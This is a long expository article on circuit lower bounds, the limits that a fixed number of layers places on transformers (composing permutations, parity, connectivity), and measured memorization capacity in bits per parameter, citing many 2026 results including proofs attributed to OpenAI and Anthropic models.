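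The absence of a known shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers had derived many other results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows as n log log n/√(log n), which is slower than any fixed fraction of n, though the algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time.

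### The first bound above linear

A superlinear bound, one that eventually exceeds every constant times n, came in November 2026 as a by-product of *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. An internal OpenAI model wrote this paper on how many operations it takes to multiply two square grids of numbers. One step of the proof concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (2026) describes this problem as well studied in research on time and space.

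Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines an argument that no method can multiply matrices faster than the 9/4 exponent allows. A faster method would make it possible to compress certain networks that test lists for repeats again and again. But the paper also proves that these networks can't shrink below a certain size.

Ryan Williams, who proved the theorem on working space, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed while reading the paper what this limit on network size meant for ordinary circuits, which the paper had not highlighted. New Scientist reported their observation on 4 December. According to Faisal, Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers don't yet understand how the model arrived at the bound.

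*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives an exact statement for ordinary two-input gates and a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's networks to such circuits. The list has 2ʷ entries of 2w bits each, so the input length is n = 2ʷ × 2w. For some η > 0 and all large enough w, every circuit that tests the list for repeats has more than n(w^η − 3)/4 gates. Since w is close to log n, this bound grows as n times a power of log n. The proof shows that η exists but gives no value for it.

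Without a value for η, nobody can say how long a list must be before the bound is useful in practice. Even if η were as large as ½, the formula would exceed the older record of 4n only when w was greater than 361. Such a list would have more than 2³⁶¹ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem matters because it breaks a barrier that had held since the 1970s, but it is of no use to an engineer working with lists of ordinary length.

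When w = 10, the input is a list of 1,024 numbers of 20 bits each, or 20,480 bits in total. Comparing every pair uses about 21 million gates. Sorting the list with a fixed pattern of comparisons and swaps, then comparing neighbours, uses about 3.4 million. The easy bound proves only that a circuit needs at least 20,479 gates. For a typical function of 20,480 bits, the number of gates needed has 6,161 digits.

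The new bound for element distinctness cannot go much above n log n, because sorting solves the problem and the best sorting circuits grow at about that rate. Proving that some problem in NP (the problems with quickly checkable solutions) has no polynomial-time algorithm would require a bound above every polynomial for a different function.

Theorists disagree about how close such a proof is. Zamir roughly estimated that a 1% chance the day before the new result might now be 5%. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote before anyone had reported the circuit bound, but the lower bound for matrix multiplication had persuaded him that a proof is not far off, because he had never expected such a bound to be much easier than separating P from NP. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still doubts that people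 or machines will find a proof in his lifetime, because nobody has a good approach to ruling out every efficient algorithm.

Part of the optimism comes from algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. Anthropic released a proof that these circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a grid. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound for an n × n grid as 2 to a power of order (log n)^(4/3). Algebraic circuits have to produce the right polynomial, whereas Boolean circuits can split numbers into bits and use tricks that algebra doesn't allow. The matrix multiplication bound is also limited to algebraic circuits, and Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that nobody has proved it for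 Boolean circuits.

### A separate circuit for every length

All these bounds apply to non-uniform circuits, meaning that the circuit for each input length can be unrelated to the others. This makes the lower bounds stronger, because they rule out any collection of unrelated circuits that would beat the bound, as well as any algorithm that would. But a small circuit for each length doesn't guarantee a single algorithm that works for all lengths.

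A function can have a very small circuit for every input length even when no algorithm can compute it. One extreme example is the function that outputs 1 on every input of length n if the n-th computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can compute this function. Yet all inputs of the same length give the same output, so the correct circuit for each length is a single gate with a constant output. No general procedure can determine which constant is right for each length.

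The class of problems with polynomial-size circuits is called P/poly, for polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The advice is an extra string given to the algorithm, and it must be the same for every input of a given length. For 20-bit inputs, an advice string of n² = 400 bits is too short to list the answers for all 1,048,576 inputs. If the advice could be 2ⁿ bits long, it could hold the whole table, and every function would be in the class. Shannon's count shows that almost all functions lie outside P/poly.

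The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers shows how advice can help. It runs a short calculation on the number with each of several "bases". A prime passes with every base, while a composite number fails with most of them, so programs usually pick bases at random and accept a tiny risk of error. For numbers of up to 64 bits, no composite passes with all of the first twelve primes (2 to 37) as bases, so storing those twelve numbers makes the test exact for about 18 quintillion inputs. The list does not work for all longer inputs, because at least one 24-digit composite passes with all twelve bases. In 1978 Leonard Adleman proved that every polynomial-time algorithm that makes random choices has advice of this kind for each input length.

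If inputs have a maximum length, every function has a circuit, because its table has finitely many rows. This includes functions that no algorithm can compute for inputs of all lengths. We therefore learn nothing about a function from the fact that some circuit or neural network could compute it on bounded inputs, and need to ask how large the circuit must be.

### A trained network as one circuit

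A trained network has a fixed number of parameters, each stored with a fixed number of bits, and in practice a maximum input length. It is therefore one finite circuit, not a family with one circuit for every input length. Its parameters act as advice for the inputs it accepts. Developers can train another network for longer inputs, and its parameters need not follow from the old ones by any rule.

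Growth rates such as "polynomial" describe families of circuits, but Shannon's argument also applies to a single network of fixed size. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so with a given architecture it can compute at most that many functions. A yes-or-no function of 34 bits has a table of about 17.2 billion bits, so there are about 2^(17.2 billion) such functions. The network can therefore compute only a vanishing share of them, however its parameters are chosen.

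In a language model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits. Two tokens therefore carry 34 bits, which is enough to exceed what the network could store as an arbitrary yes-or-no table. The network can't hold a separate answer for every possible hundred-token prompt, but it can store answers for some prompts, or for short pieces that recur in many of them, and it can use whatever regularities the task has.

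Counting can't show whether a good set of parameters exists for a particular task. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow uses neural networks to explain why P versus NP is so difficult. The clique problem asks for a group of a given size, say 300 users of a social network, who are all friends with one another. To prove that it has no efficient solution, he points out, one would have to rule out every possible set of weights and every other efficient algorithm.

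## What a fixed number of layers forces a network to do

Shannon's count bounds a circuit's total size but not its depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers as well as a fixed number of parameters, so even when a small circuit for a task exists, the network may not have enough sequential steps to run it. Extra storage can sometimes replace the missing steps, and the amount needed depends on the task.

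### Sixteen shuffles

Someone rearranges a row of five cups 16 times. Each move is one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and the task is to find the one permutation equivalent to all 16 moves in sequence. The order matters, since swapping the first two cups and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. Language models face similar tasks when they follow a log of events or a long run of edits. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that the models usually read each event correctly but have trouble combining them.

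A machine with one merging layer has to look up all 16 moves at once, so its table needs an entry for every possible list of moves, or 120¹⁶ entries (about 1.8 × 10³³). A machine with two layers can merge four groups of four moves and then merge the four results, using a table of 120⁴ entries both times. A machine with four layers can merge the moves in pairs, leaving eight, then four, two and one, with a table of only 120² entries. A machine that works through the list from left to right uses the same small table but takes 15 steps, one after another.

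| Method | Moves merged at a time | Steps in order | Table entries | Lookups in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 16 | 1 | about 1.8 × 10³³ | 1 |
| Two layers | 4 | 2 | 207,360,000 | 5 |
| Four layers | 2 | 4 | 14,400 | 15 |
| Left to right | 2 | 15 | 14,400 | 15 |

In general, D layers that each merge k items at a time can handle a list of kᴰ items, so a list of length T requires k = T^(1/D). If there are G possible moves, the table has G^(T^(1/D)) entries. For a list of 4,096 moves with G = 120, the table has 14,400 entries with twelve layers, 207 million with six and 1.8 × 10³³ with three. With a single layer, the number of entries has 8,517 digits.

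The same formula shows how little extra storage helps. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so each layer needs only one copy of its table. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could store the table for merging five moves at a time (about 25 billion entries), but not the one for six (about 3 trillion). Merging five at a time handles 15,625 moves in six layers, compared with 14 layers for merging in pairs, but it needs a table 1.7 million times larger.

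These figures treat the 120 permutations as unrelated symbols. A machine can instead write each permutation as a list of five positions and merge two of them with five lookups, so it does not need the 14,400-entry table. Merging in pairs still takes four layers, however. To use fewer layers without a huge table, the machine would need some regularity that holds across long runs of moves.

### Shallow procedures without large tables

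The four-layer method is a parallel algorithm. It works because composition is associative, so the machine can merge any neighbouring moves first as long as it keeps the moves in order. The same method works for a list of any length, and each doubling of the list adds one layer.

Often the machine must report the arrangement after every move, not only at the end. A prefix scan does this in the same number of rounds. In the first round, each position merges its move with the one just before it. In the next three rounds, it merges its result with the result two, four and then eight places back. After four rounds, each of the 16 positions holds the combined effect of every move up to and including its own. The scan performs 49 merges, compared with 15 for the left-to-right method, but needs fewer sequential steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) cites descriptions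 of such scans by Hillis and Steele (1986) and Blelloch (1990).

Carry lookahead, the fast way to add long numbers that Arora and Barak describe, is also a scan. Each column of an addition affects the carry in one of three ways. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, it sends a carry to the left regardless of what arrives from the right. If they add up to 8 or less, it sends none. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on whatever arrives. The machine merges two neighbouring columns using a table with nine entries, which keeps the effect of the left column unless that column only passes carries on, and otherwise keeps the effect of the right one.

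In 4,736 + 5,268, the units column creates a carry and the other three columns each add up to 9. Two rounds of merging show that a carry leaves the leftmost column, and the sum is 10,004. Numbers with 1,024 digits take ten rounds and use the same nine entries.

Addition needs even fewer layers if each gate can take any number of inputs. A carry leaves a column if that column or one to its right creates a carry and every column from there on passes it along. One layer of AND gates can test every such stretch of columns at once, and one layer of OR gates combines the results. For 64-digit numbers, this takes 2,080 AND gates. The number of gates grows with the square of the number of digits, while the depth stays the same.

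### Gates that count

The depth a task needs also depends on what each gate can do. Computing parity, which means finding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is hard for shallow circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. For 1,024 bits, a circuit that handles all the bits at once needs 2¹⁰²³ AND gates, one for each input with an odd number of 1s. A circuit that first finds the parity of each of 32 blocks of 32 bits, and then the parity of the results, needs about 71 billion. A circuit that works in five rounds with blocks of four bits needs only 2,728. The numbers follow the same pattern as the cups, with two possible items instead of 120.

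Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that this growth is unavoidable. A circuit of depth d made of these gates needs a size at least exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute parity. His proof removes one level of the circuit at a time, a method that *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) reuses. Fixing most of the inputs at random simplifies the bottom of the circuit so much that one can rewrite its ANDs of ORs as ORs of ANDs. The new ORs then merge with the ORs above them, which removes a level. Repeating this on a small circuit leaves one too simple to depend on all the inputs that are still free. Parity depends on all of them, so a small circuit cannot compute it.

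Håstad's bound for depth-three circuits has the square root of n in the exponent, and *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a 2026 result that goes beyond this exponent. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* cites a theorem of Valiant that limits how much flattening can increase a circuit's size. Any circuit of linear size and logarithmic depth can be turned into a depth-three circuit whose size is 2 to a power of order n / log log n. For 1,024 inputs, that exponent is about 308, ignoring constant factors, so the flattened circuit is far too large to build but still far smaller than a full table.

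Threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, remove the difficulty with parity. For 1,024 bits, the first gate tests whether at least one bit is 1, the second whether at least two are, and so on up to 1,024. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If m bits are 1, exactly the first m gates output 1, so the total is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. The circuit has 1,025 gates and depth two.

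Transformers can count in a similar way. Attention, the part of a layer that collects information from other positions, can average over the whole input to get the proportion of 1s. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that one transformer layer is enough to compute parity. Attention finds the running totals, and the feedforward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, determines whether each total is odd or even.

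Theoretical limits on transformers therefore depend on the version of the transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) states that if each attention head can attend to only one position, the network can compute no more than shallow AND/OR circuits can, so it cannot compute parity. He and colleagues note a similar limit when the precision of the network's internal numbers stays constant however long the input is.

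### Why five objects are harder than four

TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such circuits can simulate fixed-depth, log-precision transformers, so every problem that one of these transformers can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. Even with constant depth, threshold circuits can compute addition, parity and the multiplication of long numbers.

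The problem of following the five cups is probably outside it. In 1989, David Barrington proved that composing a list of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. His proof turns a circuit into a list of moves. It replaces an AND gate with two permutations, a and b, performed in the order a, b, undo a, undo b. Each input of the gate controls one permutation, which has no effect if that input is 0. If either input is 0, the moves cancel and the cups end where they started. If both are 1, a suitable choice of a and b leaves the cups in a new order. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length.

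With four cups, this construction fails after a few levels. Four cups have 24 permutations, but moves of the form "a, b, undo a, undo b" generate only 12 of them. Applying the pattern to those 12 gives four, and applying it to those four leaves only the move that does nothing. A group that shrinks to that single move in this way is called solvable. With five cups, the 120 permutations shrink to 60 and then stay at 60.

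Solvable groups allow constant depth because counting can handle them in stages. For example, suppose someone can turn a triangular tile clockwise by a third of a full turn or flip it over. A running count of the flips shows which way up the tile is before each turn. Seen from the tile's own face, a clockwise turn counts as +1 while the tile is face up and −1 while it is face down. The sum of these values, modulo 3, is the total rotation. Two stages of counting are therefore enough for a list of moves of any length, even though the order of the moves matters here too.

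Liu and colleagues extend this idea to every solvable machine with a fixed set of states. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes splits such a machine into counters and simple memory cells, with each part feeding the next. The depth of the resulting transformer depends on the number of states, not the input length. The transformer can still be very wide. For q states, Liu and colleagues give a feedforward width of up to q^(O(2^q)), plus a term proportional to the input length. With four states and the hidden constant set to 1, the first term is already about 4 billion. Some tasks need a much smaller network. To track the position of a person walking back and forth in a corridor with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues need only two layers, because attention can find the last time the person reached a wall.

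### How much depth or width is enough

The limit on following the cups applies to lists of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal study how long an input a given number of layers can handle, and prove that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading from left to right. Such a machine can follow the cups with 120 states.

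Liu and colleagues had already built transformers of logarithmic depth for these tasks, but their construction needs different parameters for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses one set of parameters for every length and repeats the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. Merging results in the right order requires each position to compute which other position to read. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can divide small whole numbers and find the remainder in seven layers, so the network can calculate these positions instead of storing them for each length.

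They estimate that a 32-layer transformer can recognise regular languages in strings of up to 107 symbols and decide connectivity (whether a path joins two points of a network) in graphs of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion vertices. Doubling the input thus takes about four more layers for strings and two for graphs. In their experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn hard regular languages also grew with the logarithm of the string length.

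Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the depth stays fixed, the width has to grow faster than any polynomial, provided the usual conjectures hold. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that at constant depth, a width proportional to the size of the graph is both necessary and sufficient for deciding connectivity in dense graphs, which seems much more favourable. The results differ because the 2025 paper defines width as how many numbers the network holds at each position, regardless of how much computation the feedforward part does with them. If a small, shallow threshold circuit could also do that computation, the whole network would be such a circuit, and connectivity would be in TC⁰, which most theorists think is false. If they are right, the wide network must contain either a very large circuit or many sequential steps within what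 counts as one layer.

Connectivity limits also come from comparing transformers with groups of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that all known methods for sparse graphs seem to need a number of rounds proportional to log n. Researchers base other bounds on the conjecture that fewer rounds are impossible, though nobody has proved it.

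Another line of work avoids conjectures by using limits on how much information a layer can carry. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions when their inputs are too long for the layer's size. An example is finding the employer of Anna's sister from a list of sisters and a list of employers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this to decoder-only transformers, in which each position sees only earlier ones. It proves that L layers cannot compose a sequence of L functions over a long input of n tokens when H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension and p the precision in bits. The proof avoids the usual obstacles to circuit bounds by using the fact that earlier positions must summarise their information without access to the later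 tokens that determine which information is needed.

This theorem applies only to enormous inputs. With 8 heads, dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, H × d × p is 8,192, so the condition requires an input length of at least 2²⁰⁸ for one layer and 2³³²⁸ for two. The theorem settles a theoretical question but can't explain a failure on any prompt a real model could process.

### Which limits rest on conjectures

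| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Shallow AND/OR circuits need exponential size for parity | none |
| Fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰ | none |
| Logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages | none |
| L small layers cannot compose L functions on very long inputs | none |
| Fixed depth and polynomial width cannot follow five cups indefinitely | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Fixed depth and polynomial width cannot decide connectivity | TC⁰ does not contain L |

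L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with working space proportional to log n. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), theorists commonly conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain L. This is a safer assumption than TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ because L contains NC¹, so any problem in NC¹ but outside TC⁰ is also in L.

Whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ is still open. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* described the difference as a standard conjecture in November 2026. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October has a title about the question. Anthropic's later proof on algebraic circuits doesn't settle it, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

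There is good reason to be cautious about such conjectures. When the exponential-time hypothesis fell in October 2026, many results that depended on it lost their support, including a bound on the time needed to find a clique, as Computational Complexity explains. The evidence could also soon get stronger, since in November Aaronson described OpenAI and Anthropic releasing one lower bound after another within a day.

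If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size could follow the cups. Those circuits might still be too large to build, since polynomial size allows sizes such as n¹⁰⁰.

### When few layers require a table

A network with few layers is pushed towards a table only when no small, shallow circuit for the task exists.

| Circuits that exist for the task | Examples | What fixed depth requires as inputs grow |
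|---|---|---|
| Small and shallow | addition; parity with threshold gates; the triangular tile | a parallel algorithm of modest size |
| Small only when deep | parity with AND and OR gates; probably the five cups | table-like growth in size |
| None that are small | almost all functions, by Shannon's count | table-like growth in size, as at any other depth |

Adding layers does not help with functions that have no small circuit. A limit on layers forces a network to replace a compact solution with a table only if the task's small circuits are all deep, and nobody knows how many everyday tasks are like this. For algebraic circuits, *Computational Complexity* cites a theorem that rules out extreme cases when the polynomial has moderate degree. It converts any polynomial-size circuit for such a polynomial into one whose depth is of order (log n)². Nobody has proved such a theorem for Boolean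 circuits in general.

Even when a table is the only option, a network often can't store it. With two merging layers, the trillion-parameter network that merges five moves at a time can follow only 25 moves, and it will probably fail on longer lists. A network with few layers therefore doesn't necessarily contain a large table for a hard task, since it may give wrong answers instead.

Errors can also shrink gradually as layers are added. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each layer can only combine operations whose order makes no difference. On short stretches of input, the error of k such layers scales as ε^(2^k), where ε measures how much the input changes the state. If ε is 0.5, this expression equals 0.25 for one layer, 0.06 for two and 0.004 for three.

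Exact answers take much more storage in these networks. Heo and colleagues prove that log₂ T + 1 layers are enough for any list of up to T moves, but the construction's internal state can grow as nᵀ/T, where n is the number of possible moves. For 16 moves of five cups, that is about 10³², or a sixteenth of the full table. Logarithmic depth therefore saves storage only if each layer can carry out a merge in which order matters.

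### What trained networks do with few layers

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces. This definition covers full tables as well as parallel algorithms, but they rule out the tables by requiring the width to stay polynomial. When they trained shallow transformers in the ordinary way to track the states of many simple machines, the transformers learned shortcuts that gave correct answers. The theory doesn't guarantee this result, because proving that good parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them.

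The transformers' learned shortcuts worked less well on inputs unlike their training data, including longer sequences. When the training data gave only some of the intermediate states, the transformers also did worse than recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time. Liu and colleagues could guide transformers towards step-by-step solutions by having them write out intermediate states.

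Later experiments with permutations of five objects show that shallow networks can fail even on short lists. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a fixed-depth transformer solved lists of up to six permutations but was at chance from length 12 onwards, even with eight times the training budget. It is unlikely to have solved lists of six by storing an answer for each one. If each item can be any of the 120 permutations, there are about 3 trillion such lists, and training could cover only a small share of them. The network must have learned some way of combining permutations that didn't extend to length 12.

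*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested transformers with two and six layers. They gave fully correct answers on at most 14.4% of strings of length 40 and on none of length 100 or more, although training had included strings of length 40. Theory doesn't fully explain the six-layer result. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn is a parallel scan with one layer for each doubling of the length, so six layers could handle up to 64 moves. The six-layer network may have had enough depth for length 40 but not learned to use it. A recurrent network, which can take more ordered steps, also became less accurate in the same tests as strings grew longer, so that ability did not guarantee that a network would learn a correct rule.

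Performance on graph tasks also depends on more than depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers learn a general method for connectivity only from the right training data. It also cites tests in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs and others in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew.

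Parity is the clearest case of a network failing at a task despite having enough layers. Heo and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of 128 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 256. A one-layer transformer got no complete sequence right, even on parity, for which one layer is enough in theory. DeltaProduct, a recurrent network that also had one layer, got every sequence right on parity and on five harder tasks, including permutations of four objects.

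The one-layer construction for parity suggests a reason for the transformer's failure. Attention does the counting, and the feedforward part has to classify each possible count as odd or even. If it learns this separately for each number, it is in effect a small lookup table with one entry per count. Sequences of 128 symbols never produce a count above 128, so training on them would not teach it the right entry for 129.

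## How much a network can store

A parameter with 16 bits of precision could in principle hold 16 bits of a table, but trained networks store much less. A network's memorization capacity is the largest number of arbitrary input-output pairs, or bits, that a network of its size can store. Most measurements on trained networks put it between one and four bits per parameter. Theorists have also proved that a network can fit N arbitrary labels with far fewer than N parameters. This is compatible with the measurements because the networks in the proofs use very many bits for each parameter.

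### About one parameter per label

To measure storage alone, researchers use random labels, which no shorter rule can reproduce. To give the right label for each of N points, a network can first project the points onto a line so that each has a different position. Each unit in the next layer then switches on at some position along the line and raises or lowers the output by a fixed amount. If four points have the labels 5, 2, 9 and 4, in order, the network starts from 5 and uses three units that add −3, +7 and −5. Each unit needs two numbers, its switching position and the size of its step, so the parameter count grows in proportion to N. The result that N − 1 units are enough dates to 1965, according to *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024).

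Adding layers reduces the number of units a network needs to fit N points, but not necessarily the number of parameters. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) showed that three-layer networks with about √N hidden units can fit most sets of N points. Connecting √N units to √N others still takes N weights. If the points can lie arbitrarily close together, no network of the usual kinds can use far fewer parameters, because some sets of N points need at least (N − 1)/2.

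### Fewer parameters with more digits

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, assumed a minimum distance between points and reduced the number of parameters needed to memorize N points to about √N. Their network packs many labels into one long number and uses its layers to unpack them.

For example, 16 points on a line can form four groups of four. One group might have points at positions 12, 15, 19 and 23 with labels 7, 3, 9 and 2. The network stores the positions as the single number 12151923 and the labels as 7392. Given the input 19, it goes through the groups until it reaches the right one and retrieves these two numbers. It then splits off one position at a time and compares it with the input. The third position matches, so it outputs the third label, 9. The real construction does this in binary, with a few units for each bit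 it extracts. With N points in about √N groups of √N, a network at most 12 units wide takes about √N layers to find the group and about √N more to unpack it.

Networks with fewer layers can apply the same method to smaller batches of points, side by side. With L layers, for any L up to √N, about N/L parameters are enough. For a million points with yes-or-no labels, the parameter counts are roughly as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

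| Layers | Parameters | Bits in each parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Vardi and colleagues prove that the total number of bits has to stay the same, using a count much like Shannon's. A network with W parameters of B bits each takes about W × (B + 2 log W) bits to describe, where the second term records which units each weight connects. There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points yes-or-no labels, so the description must be at least about N bits long to distinguish them. A separate bound from the 1990s shows that about √N parameters are necessary even if each can have unlimited precision.

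Depth therefore reduces the number of parameters here but not the amount of storage. Hellman's chains saved storage because the machine could recompute missing entries by applying a known function. Arbitrary labels aren't generated by such a function, so extra steps can only decode what the network already stores.

### Transformers with arbitrary labels

A transformer has to identify a whole sequence of tokens before it can retrieve a label. Kajitsuka and Sato show that this requires very few extra parameters. About √N parameters are enough for N sequences, almost regardless of their length. In their construction, a feedforward network turns each token into a number, and one attention layer averages the numbers over the sequence. The numbers are chosen so that the average identifies the sequence, and a second feedforward network then finds the label by Vardi and colleagues' method. Because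 an average ignores order, two sequences that differ only in word order and have the same last token must have the same label, unless the tokens also encode their positions.

If every token needs its own label, the number of parameters needed rises to about √(nN) for N sequences of n tokens. For a million sequences of 100 tokens, that is 10,000 parameters instead of 1,000, again ignoring smaller factors. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that no smaller number is enough when attention selects only the highest-scoring positions, but left the question open for ordinary attention, which gives some weight to every position. They conclude that the feedforward layers, which attach labels to tokens, are the bottleneck.

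These transformers also need about √N bits in each parameter, or √(nN) when every token has a label. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) studies transformers whose parameters have a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. It proves that memorizing some lists of N examples then takes a number of parameters roughly proportional to N, even if the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Extra time therefore doesn't make up for missing storage when the examples follow no rule. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows how to build the feedforward part of a transformer so that it stores F facts with on the order of F log F parameters, the best possible rate of growth.

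### Measuring with invented biographies

The theorems show how storage grows, but not how many bits training actually stores in each parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people. Each person had a pronoun and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined the city where the person worked. Specifying these details takes 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits.

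Stored bits were counted from the probabilities the network gave to the right answers. There were 200 possible birth cities, so knowing a person's city for certain counts as 7.6 bits. A network that gives the right city a probability of one half is credited with one bit less, or 6.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between one million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, peak capacity was about 2 bits per parameter, and no network exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 caused no measurable loss, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

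They also tested a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This one used 8.8%, yet an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much. Because the mixture-of-experts network reads only part of its storage for each token, it is more like a lookup table than an ordinary network is.

The estimate implies that a network with seven billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believed was more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This is an upper limit for well-chosen training text. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

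### Measuring with random strings

In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues wanted to separate what a network stores about particular examples from what it learns about their source. They trained transformers on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict a string better than chance only if it has stored something about that string. The amount of stored information rises as the dataset grows, until the network reaches its capacity.

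This method gave about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style networks. The study as a whole covered hundreds of networks with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 16-bit parameters would use less than a quarter of its raw storage.

### Finding the smallest network that fits

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest width at which a one-layer transformer could recall every fact in a fixed dataset. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but the objects were chosen at random. The network had to give the right object for every fact. With three relations, the smallest width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts. A logarithmic curve fitted these results well, and statistical tests rejected a straight line and a power law.

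This means that the number of facts grows exponentially with width, which seems to contradict the earlier estimates until one counts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network stores for each item in its vocabulary. Each entity had its own token, so a dataset with more entities needed a larger embedding table. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the attention and feedforward layers had 4,617 parameters and the embeddings had about 316,000. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, which is 152 bits per parameter without the embeddings but only 2.18 with them. For all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, the full count gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

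In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe how such a narrow network can work. In their construction, the embedding of each subject contains all its answers, and a small feedforward part selects the one that matches the relation. They found a similar arrangement in trained networks. When they suitably replaced the subject embeddings, the feedforward part retrieved entirely new facts without being retrained.

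The same paper shows how a network can answer a question that takes several lookups, such as finding the mother of the employer of Anna's sister. With ten relations and three lookups, each person's embedding could hold the answers to all 10³ = 1,000 possible questions in advance. Or the network could keep a table of single facts in each of three successive layers. If it writes down each intermediate answer as a token, one layer and one copy of the facts are enough. Here extra steps do save storage, because the answers to these questions can be derived from single facts.

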